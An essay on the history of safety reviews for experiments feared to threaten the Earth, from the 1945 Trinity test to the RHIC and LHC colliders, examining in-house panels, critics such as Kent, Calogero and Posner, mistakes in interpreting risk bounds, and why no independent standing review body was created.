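# Why independent review of existential-risk experiments was never institutionalized

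## The experiments, the proposals for independent review, and what the laboratories did instead

An existential-risk experiment is one that, according to some serious argument, has a chance, however small, of ending human life or destroying the Earth. Physicists have run at least three. In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb, tested its first device at the Trinity site in New Mexico after some of its scientists had asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, New York, started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) after a public argument over whether it could convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In 2008 CERN, the intergovernmental particle-physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) after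 a similar argument about black holes.

Nearly all the physicists who have studied the collider scenarios think the Earth was never in danger. The dispute that continued after the scares is about procedure. Each time, the organization that wanted to run the experiment also decided whether it was safe enough, with advice from its own staff or from people its managers had picked. After RHIC, several critics asked for a review by people with no stake in the answer. Most of them did not think disaster was likely, but they thought a laboratory should not judge the safety of its own experiment when everyone on Earth bears the risk.

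### The atmosphere in 1945

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can in principle fuse and release energy. If fusion in the air heated by the explosion released energy faster than that air lost it, the burning would keep spreading. Teller's colleagues worked on the problem before the first nuclear test. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar worry.

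Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report dated 1946, the year after the explosion. They argued from well-established physics that a nitrogen reaction would not sustain itself. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent judges their case convincing in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). Teller and his colleagues also conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they thought further work highly desirable.

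They gave no figure for the risk. One appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of global catastrophe exceeded about three in a million, and calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

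Nobody outside the Manhattan Project took part in assessing the risk of the Trinity test. Outsiders could not have done so in wartime, and Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that the question was still not public in 1946. Secrecy adequately explains the lack of independent review at Trinity, but not at the colliders, which civilian laboratories built openly.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

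RHIC smashed gold nuclei together to briefly recreate the hot mix of quarks that filled the early universe. Quarks are the particles inside protons and neutrons, and ordinary nuclei contain only two kinds, up and down. Some theorists had speculated that matter with a large share of a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of this hypothetical matter is called a strangelet.

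A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei, which are also positively charged. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb one nucleus after another until the Earth was a very dense sphere about a hundred metres across.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law-review study of the collider disputes, traces the alarm over RHIC to the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, in which a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether the collider might make black holes. In a reply printed by the magazine, Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, dismissed the idea but called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he did not think a strangelet disaster was plausible. On July 18 the *Sunday Times* of London ran a story about a machine that could destroy the Earth. Brookhaven responded the next day with a statement,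 *Theoretical RHIC Risks* (1999).

That same month John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, appointed four physicists to look into it: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself. He asked them to reduce the arguments bearing on the safety of each scenario "to a single comprehensive report". They finished on September 28. The laboratory celebrated the collider's commissioning on October 4 and posted the report two days later. With it came a *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), in which Jaffe said there were "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios". Collisions began the following summer.

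The revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, their most stable form would have to carry negative charge, and a collision of gold nuclei would have to be able to make one. The panel thought this last condition less likely to be met at RHIC than at older, lower-energy machines, because a hotter collision is less likely to form a large, fragile object. It thought each of the four conditions unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to believe the last two.

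### The cosmic-ray argument

Theory about an unobserved form of matter might be wrong, so the panel also looked for evidence that relied less on it. Cosmic rays are particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel through space at close to the speed of light and hit whatever is in their path. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply. The cosmic-ray argument is that collider collisions are safe because similar ones have been happening for billions of years without visible disaster.

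The calculation starts with a count of the natural collisions that resemble those planned for the collider. If none of them caused a catastrophe, the chance of one per collision is unlikely to be much more than one divided by that count. Multiplying this figure by the number of planned collisions gives a risk bound, which is an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The true probability could be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

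The argument works best against vacuum decay, the idea that empty space is not in its most stable state and that a violent enough collision could start a bubble of a more stable one. The bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so a collision almost anywhere in the visible universe counts as a test. In 1983, when RHIC was only a proposal, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred. RHIC was to make about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. The bound on the risk is the ratio of the two, 2 × 10^-36.

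Differences in speed complicate the comparison between colliders and cosmic rays for strangelets. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so a new particle can be left almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products fly on into the rock, and a strangelet might break up before it stopped. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on the lunar surface over five billion years. They cut this by a factor of a million to allow for break-up, which left 10^22 effective trials and an upper bound on the risk from RHIC's ten years of operation of 2 × 10^-11, or one in fifty billion.

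The answer depends heavily on what counts as a similar collision. Iron is lighter than gold, and most of those lunar impacts had less energy than RHIC's collisions. If only very heavy nuclei at full RHIC energy count, the effective number of trials on the Moon falls to about 2 × 10^11, the same number RHIC was going to produce. The upper bound on the risk is then 1, so the Moon's survival does not limit the risk at all.

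In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) instead considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space, where the products can end up nearly at rest. Any strangelets would drift until a forming star swept them up, and the star would then blow up in something like a supernova. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the three derived a bound of 2 × 10^-8, or one in fifty million, and concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". This argument has its own gap, since a strangelet that decayed before a star could form would leave no trace in the sky but might still last long enough in a laboratory to do harm.

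Jaffe and colleagues admitted as much. On worst-case assumptions, they wrote, there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They considered those assumptions contrived, and rested their case on the theory. That is a reasonable position for a physicist to hold. It does mean that the public reassurance came down in the end to the judgment of experts about what is physically plausible, which makes it matter more who the experts were. (Both groups had also misread what their own risk bounds implied, as Kent pointed out to them.)

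### Black holes at CERN

In 1999 the RHIC panel dismissed black holes as far beyond the collider's reach. Gravity between particles is so weak that RHIC fell short of making one by a factor of at least 10^22, and according to Johnson the original report called an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, pointed out that gravity could become strong at very short distances if space has extra hidden dimensions. In that case the LHC might make microscopic black holes, perhaps one every second.

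Luciano Maiani, CERN's director general, appointed a six-member committee to study the new machine. Its report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), accepted that the machine would produce black holes if the new theories were right, but concluded that the black holes posed no conceivable risk because they would evaporate at once. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that quantum effects make every black hole radiate energy away, and that the smallest do so fastest. Physicists almost universally accept this, although nobody has observed it.

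William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish Hawking radiation, wrote with Ralf Schützhold in 2004 that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate, and that critics of the LHC had missed his point. But a safety case centered on a single unobserved effect was now awkward to defend. CERN set up a second panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, in 2007, as *Physics World* reported.

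The new group had five members, four of them from CERN's own theory division. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with the estimate that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programs. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programs, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10^31.

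The group then addressed the problem of speed, which applies to black holes as well as strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might shoot straight through the Earth, while one made at CERN might stay. Most black holes would carry electric charge from the quarks that formed them, and a charged object slows down and stops inside the Earth or the Sun. Both bodies have survived, so stable charged black holes either do not form or do no harm. A neutral black hole would pass through the Earth but not through a white dwarf or a neutron star, the extremely dense remains of dead stars. For this case the group relied on a long technical paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who was also one of the group's five members. If there are seven or more dimensions in total, a trapped black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. If there are only five or six,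 black holes would grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Either way, the group found "no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC".

Opponents of the LHC also warned that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, might make protons decay as it traveled. Ellis and colleagues replied that the monopoles theorists expect to do this are far too heavy for the LHC to make, and that a light one would destroy about a microgram of matter before leaving the Earth. They argued that the collisions would be too hot for strangelets to form, comparing the odds to finding an ice cube in a furnace. By then they had results from RHIC, which were consistent with this explanation.

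Two legal studies treat this history as a warning. Johnson describes a pattern in which physicists present an argument as beyond doubt, quietly drop it when someone finds a weakness, and present its replacement with the same conviction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar complaint about the black-hole case, but adds that none of this makes the LHC dangerous. The charge is partly unfair. New theory appeared in 2001, and the safety case rightly changed in response. The 2008 argument is also better than the 2003 one, since it holds even if Hawking was wrong. Still, physicists claimed total confidence in 1999, 2003 and 2008 while their reasons changed, so an outsider who cannot follow the physics learns little from that confidence.

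### Four questions about a reviewer

CERN describes its 2003 group as independent scientists, so the term needs defining. Independent review means a safety assessment by people whom the experimenters did not choose and who gain nothing from the experiment going ahead. One can judge an arrangement by who appoints the reviewers, what they stand to gain, whether the body is permanent, and whether it can stop an experiment. A standing body is a permanent reviewer with a fixed mandate, and an in-house panel is a group of experts whom the laboratory appoints to review its own experiment.

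| Panel | Appointed by | Members' stake | Permanent | Power to stop the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC panel, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | Interest in RHIC's data or a part in its experiments | No | None |
| LHC Safety Study Group, 2003 | CERN's director general | One of six employed at CERN | No | None |
| LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008 | CERN's management | Four of five employed at CERN | No | None |

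All three panels were in-house. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote that the RHIC panel's members were either planning to take part in RHIC experiments or deeply interested in the results. The 2003 group came closest to independence, with five of its six members employed at universities and institutes elsewhere in Europe. But CERN then gave the harder question to a group drawn mostly from its own staff.

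CERN did submit the 2008 report to its Scientific Policy Committee, a permanent group of external scientists that advises the CERN Council, which represents the member states. The committee is the closest this history comes to a standing review body. But its job is to advise CERN on its scientific program, and it endorsed a finished report instead of making its own assessment. The paper by Giddings and Mangano also went through anonymous peer review at *Physical Review D*, whose referees CERN did not choose. The referees judged whether the paper was sound enough to publish and were not asked whether the collider should run.

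### What the critics asked for

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, had been secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament organization, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. Private conversations about RHIC disturbed him because most of his colleagues seemed more worried about public relations than about getting the facts straight. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero 2001), he proposed that a blue team of experts try to assess the risk objectively, while a red team acted as devil's advocate and made a genuine effort to prove the experiment dangerous. The two teams would then debate their findings. He thought the existing reports were all blue-team work. He also wanted the assessment done before a laboratory had spent so much that cancellation became unthinkable, and said he would be puzzled if it cost less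 than a few percent of the price of the apparatus.

Calogero accepted the experts' view that the colliders were safe, and he preferred to leave the final decision on CERN's experiments with CERN. The teams he proposed would have improved the advice behind that decision.

Kent instead wanted general agreement on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and serious research well in advance on whether the experiment met it. He wanted experts with no stake to take part in both debates. He objected to leaving the threshold to the personal standards of the scientists a laboratory chose to consult, since physicists have no special knowledge of how much risk the public should bear. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, complained that the RHIC theorists "seemed to have aimed to reassure the public". In his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, he argued that an experiment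 with a conceivable doomsday outcome should not go ahead until the public or its representatives accept the risk.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner weighed the costs and benefits of RHIC and concluded that it was probably not worth the risk. He wanted a permanent federal board to review research projects in specified fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. No other proposal would have created a standing body with that power. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* supported a public panel of experts along Posner's lines, and added that its meetings should be open and that dangerous experiments needed a body of law. As an American body, Posner's board could have stopped RHIC but not the LHC.

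The last and most modest of these appeals came in 2014, after Congress ordered a nine-member commission to examine how well the Department of Energy's laboratories spent their money. Eric Johnson and Michael Baram, both law professors, argued in the International Business Times that the commission should also examine whether RHIC was safe. They pointed out that the 1999 report had assumed a ten-year run, and the collider was entering its fifteenth year. After the next upgrade, it would produce collisions at twenty times the rate of the original design. The coming run would also use low energies, which physicists consider more likely to make strangelets. According to Physics Today's *Independent commission to evaluate DOE labs* (2014), the department instead asked the commission to examine the laboratories' priorities, overlap between them and possible mismanagement.

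### How the laboratories replied

The laboratories responded to criticisms of the physics but not of the procedure, and none published a rebuttal of the case for independent review. After Kent's criticisms, the RHIC panel rewrote its report, removed the claim that its weaker bounds left a "comfortable margin of error", and said that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven neither sought fresh authorization based on the new version nor drew public attention to it. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the old version.

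CERN collected endorsements of the 2008 report and lists them on its public page, *Safety of the LHC*. They come from the particle physicists' division of the American Physical Society, their German counterparts, Britain's Institute of Physics and Nobel laureates. One statement by laureates, signed by Wilczek of the 1999 panel and two others, calls the concerns "merely hypothetical and speculative". The endorsements are good evidence that the physics community agreed with the report's conclusion, but that agreement was never in question, and the same community wanted the LHC to run. Critics who went to court got no ruling on the merits.

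### Where matters stand in 2026

RHIC made its last collisions in February 2026, and Brookhaven plans to use its tunnel for a new machine, the Electron-Ion Collider. The safety report was based on ten years of running but was still in use after twenty-five. Johnson found in 2016 that nobody had reassessed the risk despite upgrades to the collider.

The LHC is in a long shutdown for its High-Luminosity upgrade, which should raise the total number of collisions about tenfold. CERN's member states have also been considering a successor, the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel about 91 kilometres around, but have not yet approved its construction. In May 2026, CERN's public safety case still rested on the reports of 2003 and 2008, with a 2011 addendum that used the LHC's first heavy-ion data to confirm the argument about strangelets. CERN's safety web page listed no outside review of catastrophic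 risk from the upgrade or the new collider. The page may not list everything CERN has commissioned, but CERN would have had every reason to publicize such a review.

This may matter little for the upgrade. Even with ten times as many collisions, the cosmic-ray collisions over the Earth's history would still equal some ten thousand LHC programs. It may matter more for the Future Circular Collider, whose later stage would collide protons at up to about 100 trillion electronvolts, seven times the LHC's design energy. To match that, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target needs about fifty times more energy than it needs to match the LHC, and such rays are much rarer. The argument probably still holds, because the most energetic cosmic rays have even more energy, but someone will have to redo the count. There is still time to decide who, because that stage is decades away, and the work could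 still be done before the money is spent, as Calogero wanted.

A December 1977 presidential directive, which replaced a 1963 memorandum, provides for White House review of certain large experiments. Apart from that, neither the United States nor Europe has anything like the standing body that Posner described. People who have asked why usually give one or more of five explanations. Many of them say that only physicists in the field are competent to judge the danger. No regulator has authority over CERN, and the Department of Energy answers for its own laboratories. The probabilities looked so small that a review seemed a waste of effort. No organized group had both a continuing interest in the proposals and the means to press for them. And the laboratories feared that if they submitted one experiment to outsiders, they would have to submit the next one too.

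## The claim that only insiders are competent to judge

The argument for leaving a safety review to the laboratory starts from how few people outside nuclear and particle physics can say anything useful about strangelets. Without the theory of how quarks bind together, nobody can state precisely what would make a strangelet dangerous, let alone check whether RHIC could produce one. An engineer can inspect a dam that someone else built because many engineers know how dams work and some dams have failed, but there are no past strangelet failures to study.

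Most of the people who can use the theory also work on it, and they want the experiment's data. According to Johnson's *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, around half the world's particle physicists are involved in research at CERN, and the rest are their friends and acquaintances. A director who wants a competent review therefore appoints physicists with a stake in the experiment, and can say in good faith that nobody better was available. Outsiders lack these physicists' credentials. The specialists can often show what is wrong with an outsider's objection about physics, but they may also treat objections about probability, or about how much danger the public should bear, as laymen's mistakes about physics.

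Judges have accepted the claim too. In 1987 a US federal appeals court rejected negligence claims over radiation injuries from atmospheric bomb tests. Johnson quotes its view that a court "would be ill-equipped to evaluate the judgments concerning safety" that the test officials had made.

### What the specialists got right

Specialists did clear up mistakes that a lay panel might have let through. Some of the alarm over RHIC seemed to rest on the record total energy of its collisions. Jaffe and colleagues explained that total energy is the wrong measure of danger, since a bat hitting a fastball involves far more of it. The relevant quantity is how much energy goes into a very small volume, and on the best measure of that, older machines had already gone further than RHIC would.

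The panel also answered Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped start the controversy. Wagner had suggested in correspondence that even a positively charged strangelet might grow without limit by fusing with nearby light elements. The panel calculated that a strangelet containing all the protons and neutrons of two gold nuclei would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10^-200,000 per second, which is effectively never. Wagner's question was reasonable, but it took a nuclear physicist to answer it.

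The later work on the LHC is harder still. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had to work out how a stable black hole would grow inside the Earth under several different theories of gravity. In the worst case, it might consume the planet in about 300,000 years, and they used white dwarfs to rule that case out. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a danger remained, they replied before the collider started, although Johnson notes that they did not answer all of Plaga's points. A board of laymen probably could not have produced or refereed any of this work.

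John Ellis, a CERN theorist and co-author of the 2008 safety report, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson cites the remark in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* as a sign that CERN's physicists knew the answer they wanted. But Ellis also said that every new scenario led back to the cosmic-ray argument, and that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case, so a kinder reading is that he thought the matter was already settled and only needed to be demonstrated. Even so, someone who sets out to demonstrate a conclusion will probably search less hard for its flaws.

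Specialists have also dismissed outsiders who were right. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack proposed that the uranium nucleus might split, and Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter in the field, rejected the idea. Johnson adds that Robert Oppenheimer later gave several theoretical reasons why fission was impossible, and changed his mind only when a colleague showed him the signals on an oscilloscope. These stories are weaker evidence than Johnson suggests, because nobody records how often specialists are right to dismiss outsiders. They do show that physicists accepted their mistake after seeing experimental evidence. If a collider safety case wrongly ruled out a catastrophe, the experiment that revealed the error could also cause the catastrophe.

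### One in ten thousand

The RHIC reports allow a closer test of the claim, because both groups of specialists published their arithmetic.

Jaffe and colleagues estimated that RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. If each had a 5 × 10^-12 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the machine would make one on average. They then calculated how many dangerous strangelets the same chance would have produced on the Moon. Counting only iron nuclei striking lunar iron at RHIC's energy, they got about 10^11. Most of these would have broken up in the lunar soil, but even with the panel's largest allowance for break-up, a factor of ten million, about 10,000 would have survived to destroy the Moon. The Moon's survival is therefore evidence that the chance is much lower. In its original report, the panel said that this case, and a similar one with heavier nuclei at lower energy, left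 "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent used the result to bound the risk. One strangelet at RHIC corresponds to 10,000 on the Moon, and the Moon could easily have survived if the expected number there was only one. Its survival therefore shows only that the risk of destroying the Earth is at most about one in 10,000, or about one in 50,000 in the case with heavier nuclei. Kent wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public by calling the one-in-10,000 bound comfortable.

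In a note added in 2015, he guessed at how four able physicists had come to do so. If p is the chance of disaster at RHIC, and p is small, the chance that the Moon would have survived is roughly e^(-10,000p). If disaster were close to certain, the Moon's chance of survival would be something like e^-10,000, which is so small that it seems to settle the question. But at p = 1/10,000, the Moon survives with probability e^-1, or 37 percent. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence that RHIC was not bound to destroy the Earth, but hardly any evidence against a risk of one in 10,000. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it rules out only risks above about three in 10,000.

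When the panel rewrote its report after Kent's criticisms, it also refined the calculation and tightened the bound by a factor of ten. The May 2000 version implies a bound of about one in 100,000 for the same case.

Kent's own paper also contained an error. The version published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2004 gives the original bound as one in 5,000. Johnson, a law professor, repeated that figure in a 2009 article. A few years later he tried to derive it from the panel's report and could not, so he wrote to Kent, who found that he had doubled the probability and posted a correction in July 2015. The error did not affect Kent's argument, but it had been in print for eleven years when a lawyer's question led to its correction.

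### Five hundred million years

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by three CERN theorists, misread its own bound in a different way. Its supernova argument put the chance of making a dangerous strangelet below 10^-19 per collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the annual risk was below 2 × 10^-9, or one in 500 million. Its "extremely conservative conclusion" was that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

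Suppose the annual risk were exactly one in 500 million. The chance of getting through one year would be 1 - 1/500,000,000. The chance of getting through 500 million years would be that number raised to the power of 500 million, which is about 1/e, or 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance that RHIC destroys the Earth at some point in that time. Johnson compares the claim to saying that a house will be safe for a hundred years on land that floods once a century. If its assumptions held, the bound did show that ten years of running carried a risk of no more than one in 50 million.

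The RHIC panel then misdescribed the same result. Jaffe and colleagues called the CERN limit "a factor of 10^8 below the value required for the safety of RHIC". They apparently meant 5 × 10^-12 per collision, the level at which RHIC would make one killer strangelet in its ten-year run. That is a threshold for probable destruction, not for safety. Kent pointed out that a bound 10^8 times weaker than the CERN one would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years.

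These are all mistakes about what a probability bound means, not about nuclear physics, and a statistician or an actuary with no knowledge of particle physics could have found them. Other physicists did not find them quickly. In December 1999 Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson of Harvard, who had called the concern a fair one that somebody had to raise, wrote in *Nature* that the two papers had answered it decisively. Kent wrote to the CERN group the following month.

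### Where the two groups disagreed

Newspapers reported that two teams of experts had reached the same reassuring conclusion. Francesco Calogero noticed that each team had found a flaw in the other's argument, which by Johnson's account the press had missed.

The CERN theorists argued that the Moon's survival is no test of the danger if RHIC produces strangelets almost at rest. Even without that problem, they estimated, the Moon's survival limited the risk only to about one in a thousand over five years. The RHIC panel considered production at rest unphysical, but it could not use the Moon to address that case and relied instead on the CERN group's supernova argument. Its revised report then acknowledged the gap in that argument.

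They also disagreed about theory. Jaffe's panel based its case on theory, which it held was enough on its own to exclude a dangerous strangelet. The CERN theorists found it very hard to imagine how RHIC could make one, but wrote in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the question "cannot be settled theoretically with the tools at our disposal". They relied instead on astronomical arguments, which the panel eventually admitted could fail.

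Kent observes that the theoretical and astronomical arguments for safety are not independent, because the astronomical bounds depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, slow down and break up. A surprise in the theory could therefore undermine both arguments. This weakens the reply a physicist might make, that both would have to be wrong for anyone to come to harm.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate to see how many such assumptions there were. The supernova bound, for example, depends on the cube of the highest speed at which a strangelet can hit a nucleus and survive. The CERN group put that speed at a tenth of the speed of light, by analogy with ordinary nuclei. If it were actually a hundredth, the bound would be a thousand times weaker. Strangelets might also become harmless when they meet hydrogen,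 which fills the space between the stars, but still grow when they meet the heavier elements found in a laboratory.

Kent even found a gap in the claim that positively charged strangelets pose no threat. The claim holds in the wall of a collider, where electrical repulsion keeps nuclei away, but it might not hold inside the Sun, where gravity would overwhelm the repulsion. People send spacecraft toward the Sun, perhaps sometimes with recycled laboratory parts on board. Kent thought this risk was pretty small, and he did not claim that any of the other loopholes was real, but he objected that nobody had asked how confident one could be that they were not.

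Kent is a theoretical physicist, and a lay critic could not have written that paper, so the claim about competence holds up in that respect. But Kent, Calogero and Martin Rees had no part in running RHIC, so competent people without a direct stake did exist, and some of them were willing to spend months on the question. The relevant knowledge was also not confined to insiders. The RHIC panel consulted specialists in cosmic rays, took advice on the composition of the Moon and used measurements of iron from six Apollo landing sites. The CERN group's argument depended on how often stars explode, and H. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomer who gave an affidavit in a lawsuit against RHIC, called that part of it wholly faulty. A reviewing panel could have included people from all these fields who had nothing to gain from gold collisions.

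### What the reviewers stood to gain

Richard Posner objected that the RHIC panel members had an interest in the experiments, but he did not accuse them of dishonesty. In the passage Johnson quotes, Posner says that career concerns can influence judgment where the science is uncertain, and that scientists can be overconfident like anyone else. On the first page of their report, all four panel members acknowledge research funding from the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven. The competing paper came entirely from CERN's theory division, and CERN was planning its own heavy-ion experiment.

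An interest of this kind can affect the many judgments the authors had to make, such as whether iron is a fair substitute for gold or whether a margin counts as comfortable, though it cannot change the mass of an iron nucleus. All the misreadings that Kent found in the two reports made RHIC look safer than the calculations did. (His own slip made the panel's bound look worse than it was.) People probably check a number less carefully when it suits them. That is only a handful of errors, though, and if there was a bias, it shows in how the two groups described their results. In the calculations, both groups often chose against their own interest. The panel used the lowest of the six lunar iron measurements and rounded it down, and the CERN group made one worst-case assumption after another.

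Johnson also suspects that physicists at Brookhaven had reason to keep doubts to themselves. He cites Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote in 1957, as chair of the laboratory's physics department, that the new style of work called for "personality traits which enhance loyalty" as well as experimental skill. Goudsmit wanted to deny use of the Cosmotron, then the laboratory's main accelerator, to anyone whose temperament might harm the cooperative spirit, however good a physicist he was. Johnson infers that a physicist who gave the slightest support to a catastrophe scenario could expect his career to suffer.

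This passage is weak evidence for what happened in 1999. Goudsmit was writing four decades earlier about how to share a crowded machine, not about safety, and Johnson names no one whom Brookhaven punished for raising the strangelet question. The passage does still illustrate that a young experimenter needs time on the accelerator and that the laboratory decides who gets it. An outside reviewer would not have to worry about losing that time.

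Funding does not always prevent criticism, either. Kent thanks CERN for financial and other support during the work on his 2003 paper, which is the most detailed attack on a safety argument made by CERN's own theorists. That support is to CERN's credit, and it complicates any simple division between insiders and outsiders.

### How likely, and how much is too much

In December 1942 Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. The scientists had considered that the chain reaction might run out of control in the middle of the city. Arthur Compton, who ran the project, approved the experiment and chose not to tell the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins. Johnson takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and Compton's memoir. According to Rhodes, Compton didn't tell Hutchins because he believed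 he should not ask a lawyer to judge a matter of nuclear physics.

Compton explained that Hutchins would have had to think of the university's welfare, and on that basis could only have said no. "And this answer would have been wrong," Compton wrote. "So I assumed the responsibility myself."

Compton was right about the reactor, which worked without harming anyone, and in wartime he might have been right to go ahead whatever Hutchins said. But whether the reactor would run away is a separate question from whether the university should accept the chance that it might. Fermi was the best person in the world to answer the first question, but answering the second was Hutchins's job, and he could have done it after ten minutes with Fermi. Compton kept the second question from Hutchins because he expected him to understand it and refuse, not because he thought a lawyer would fail to understand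 it.

Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, recalled disagreeing with Fermi about what caution required. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Both were leading physicists, but their training in physics did not settle what to do about a possibility that neither could yet confirm.

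The debate over RHIC mixed the same two questions. Kent set aside the nuclear theory and asked only whether the astronomical bounds would be reassuring by themselves. His test was to suppose that the true risk equaled the bound and ask whether one would still go ahead. He multiplied each bound by the world population, then about six billion. The CERN group's bound of 2 × 10^-8 allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the panel's weakest revised bound, 10^-5, up to 60,000. If RHIC had been certain to kill 120 people, he argued, no government would have authorized it. Most theories of risk treat a small chance of a vast loss as at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the expected loss, which is why people buy insurance. On that view, a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone is no better than 120 certain deaths.

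He then looked for a standard that a public body had already adopted. For accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people, Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year. The human population is about a billion times larger than such a group. Scaling the limit down in proportion gives an acceptable risk of extinction well below 10^-15 a year. If future generations count equally and humanity might last as long as the Earth does, the limit drops to about 10^-22.

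Every step of this is open to dispute, as Kent says. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population of the world. He may have meant that a bound is not an estimate, which is true, and Kent stresses it himself. But multiplying a probability by a number of deaths is routine in risk analysis, and De Rújula's knowledge of quarks gave him no special authority to reject it.

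People at both laboratories did discuss a standard of their own, the asteroid test, which appears in a February 2000 internal memo to Brookhaven's director, John Marburger. Under this test, an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid, which Kent puts at between 10^-8 and 10^-9 a year. The CERN bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year falls inside that range, and the panel's two weaker lunar bounds fail the test. Kent doubts that the test makes sense, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. Many thoughtful people disagree. This is an ethical question, and the laboratories were discussing it in private, among physicists and administrators.

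By the time of the LHC, CERN had found a way to avoid the second question. Jos Engelen, its chief scientific officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that after a talk by Ellis in 2008, an audience member congratulated him for wisely not using the word "probability", and that Ellis agreed. If the risk is zero, nobody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The physicists had a respectable reason for talking this way. Kent himself says that the risk from strangelets, for instance, really is zero if current theory is correct, but the official answer left out that condition.

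### What the physicists can say in reply

Their best reply is that the errors did not affect the main argument. Kent finds the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets generally convincing, and he never tried to refute it. The panel made its mistakes in a backup argument, which its members said they did not need. When a qualified critic wrote to them, they corrected the report within months, as scientists are supposed to do and faster than many regulators would have.

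That reply would be more convincing if the laboratory and the press had not relied so heavily on the second line of defense to reassure the public. It also does little to support the claim that only insiders are competent to judge. The panel's members responded to Kent because his points were good, and those points would have been just as good if an official reviewer had made them before the collider started.

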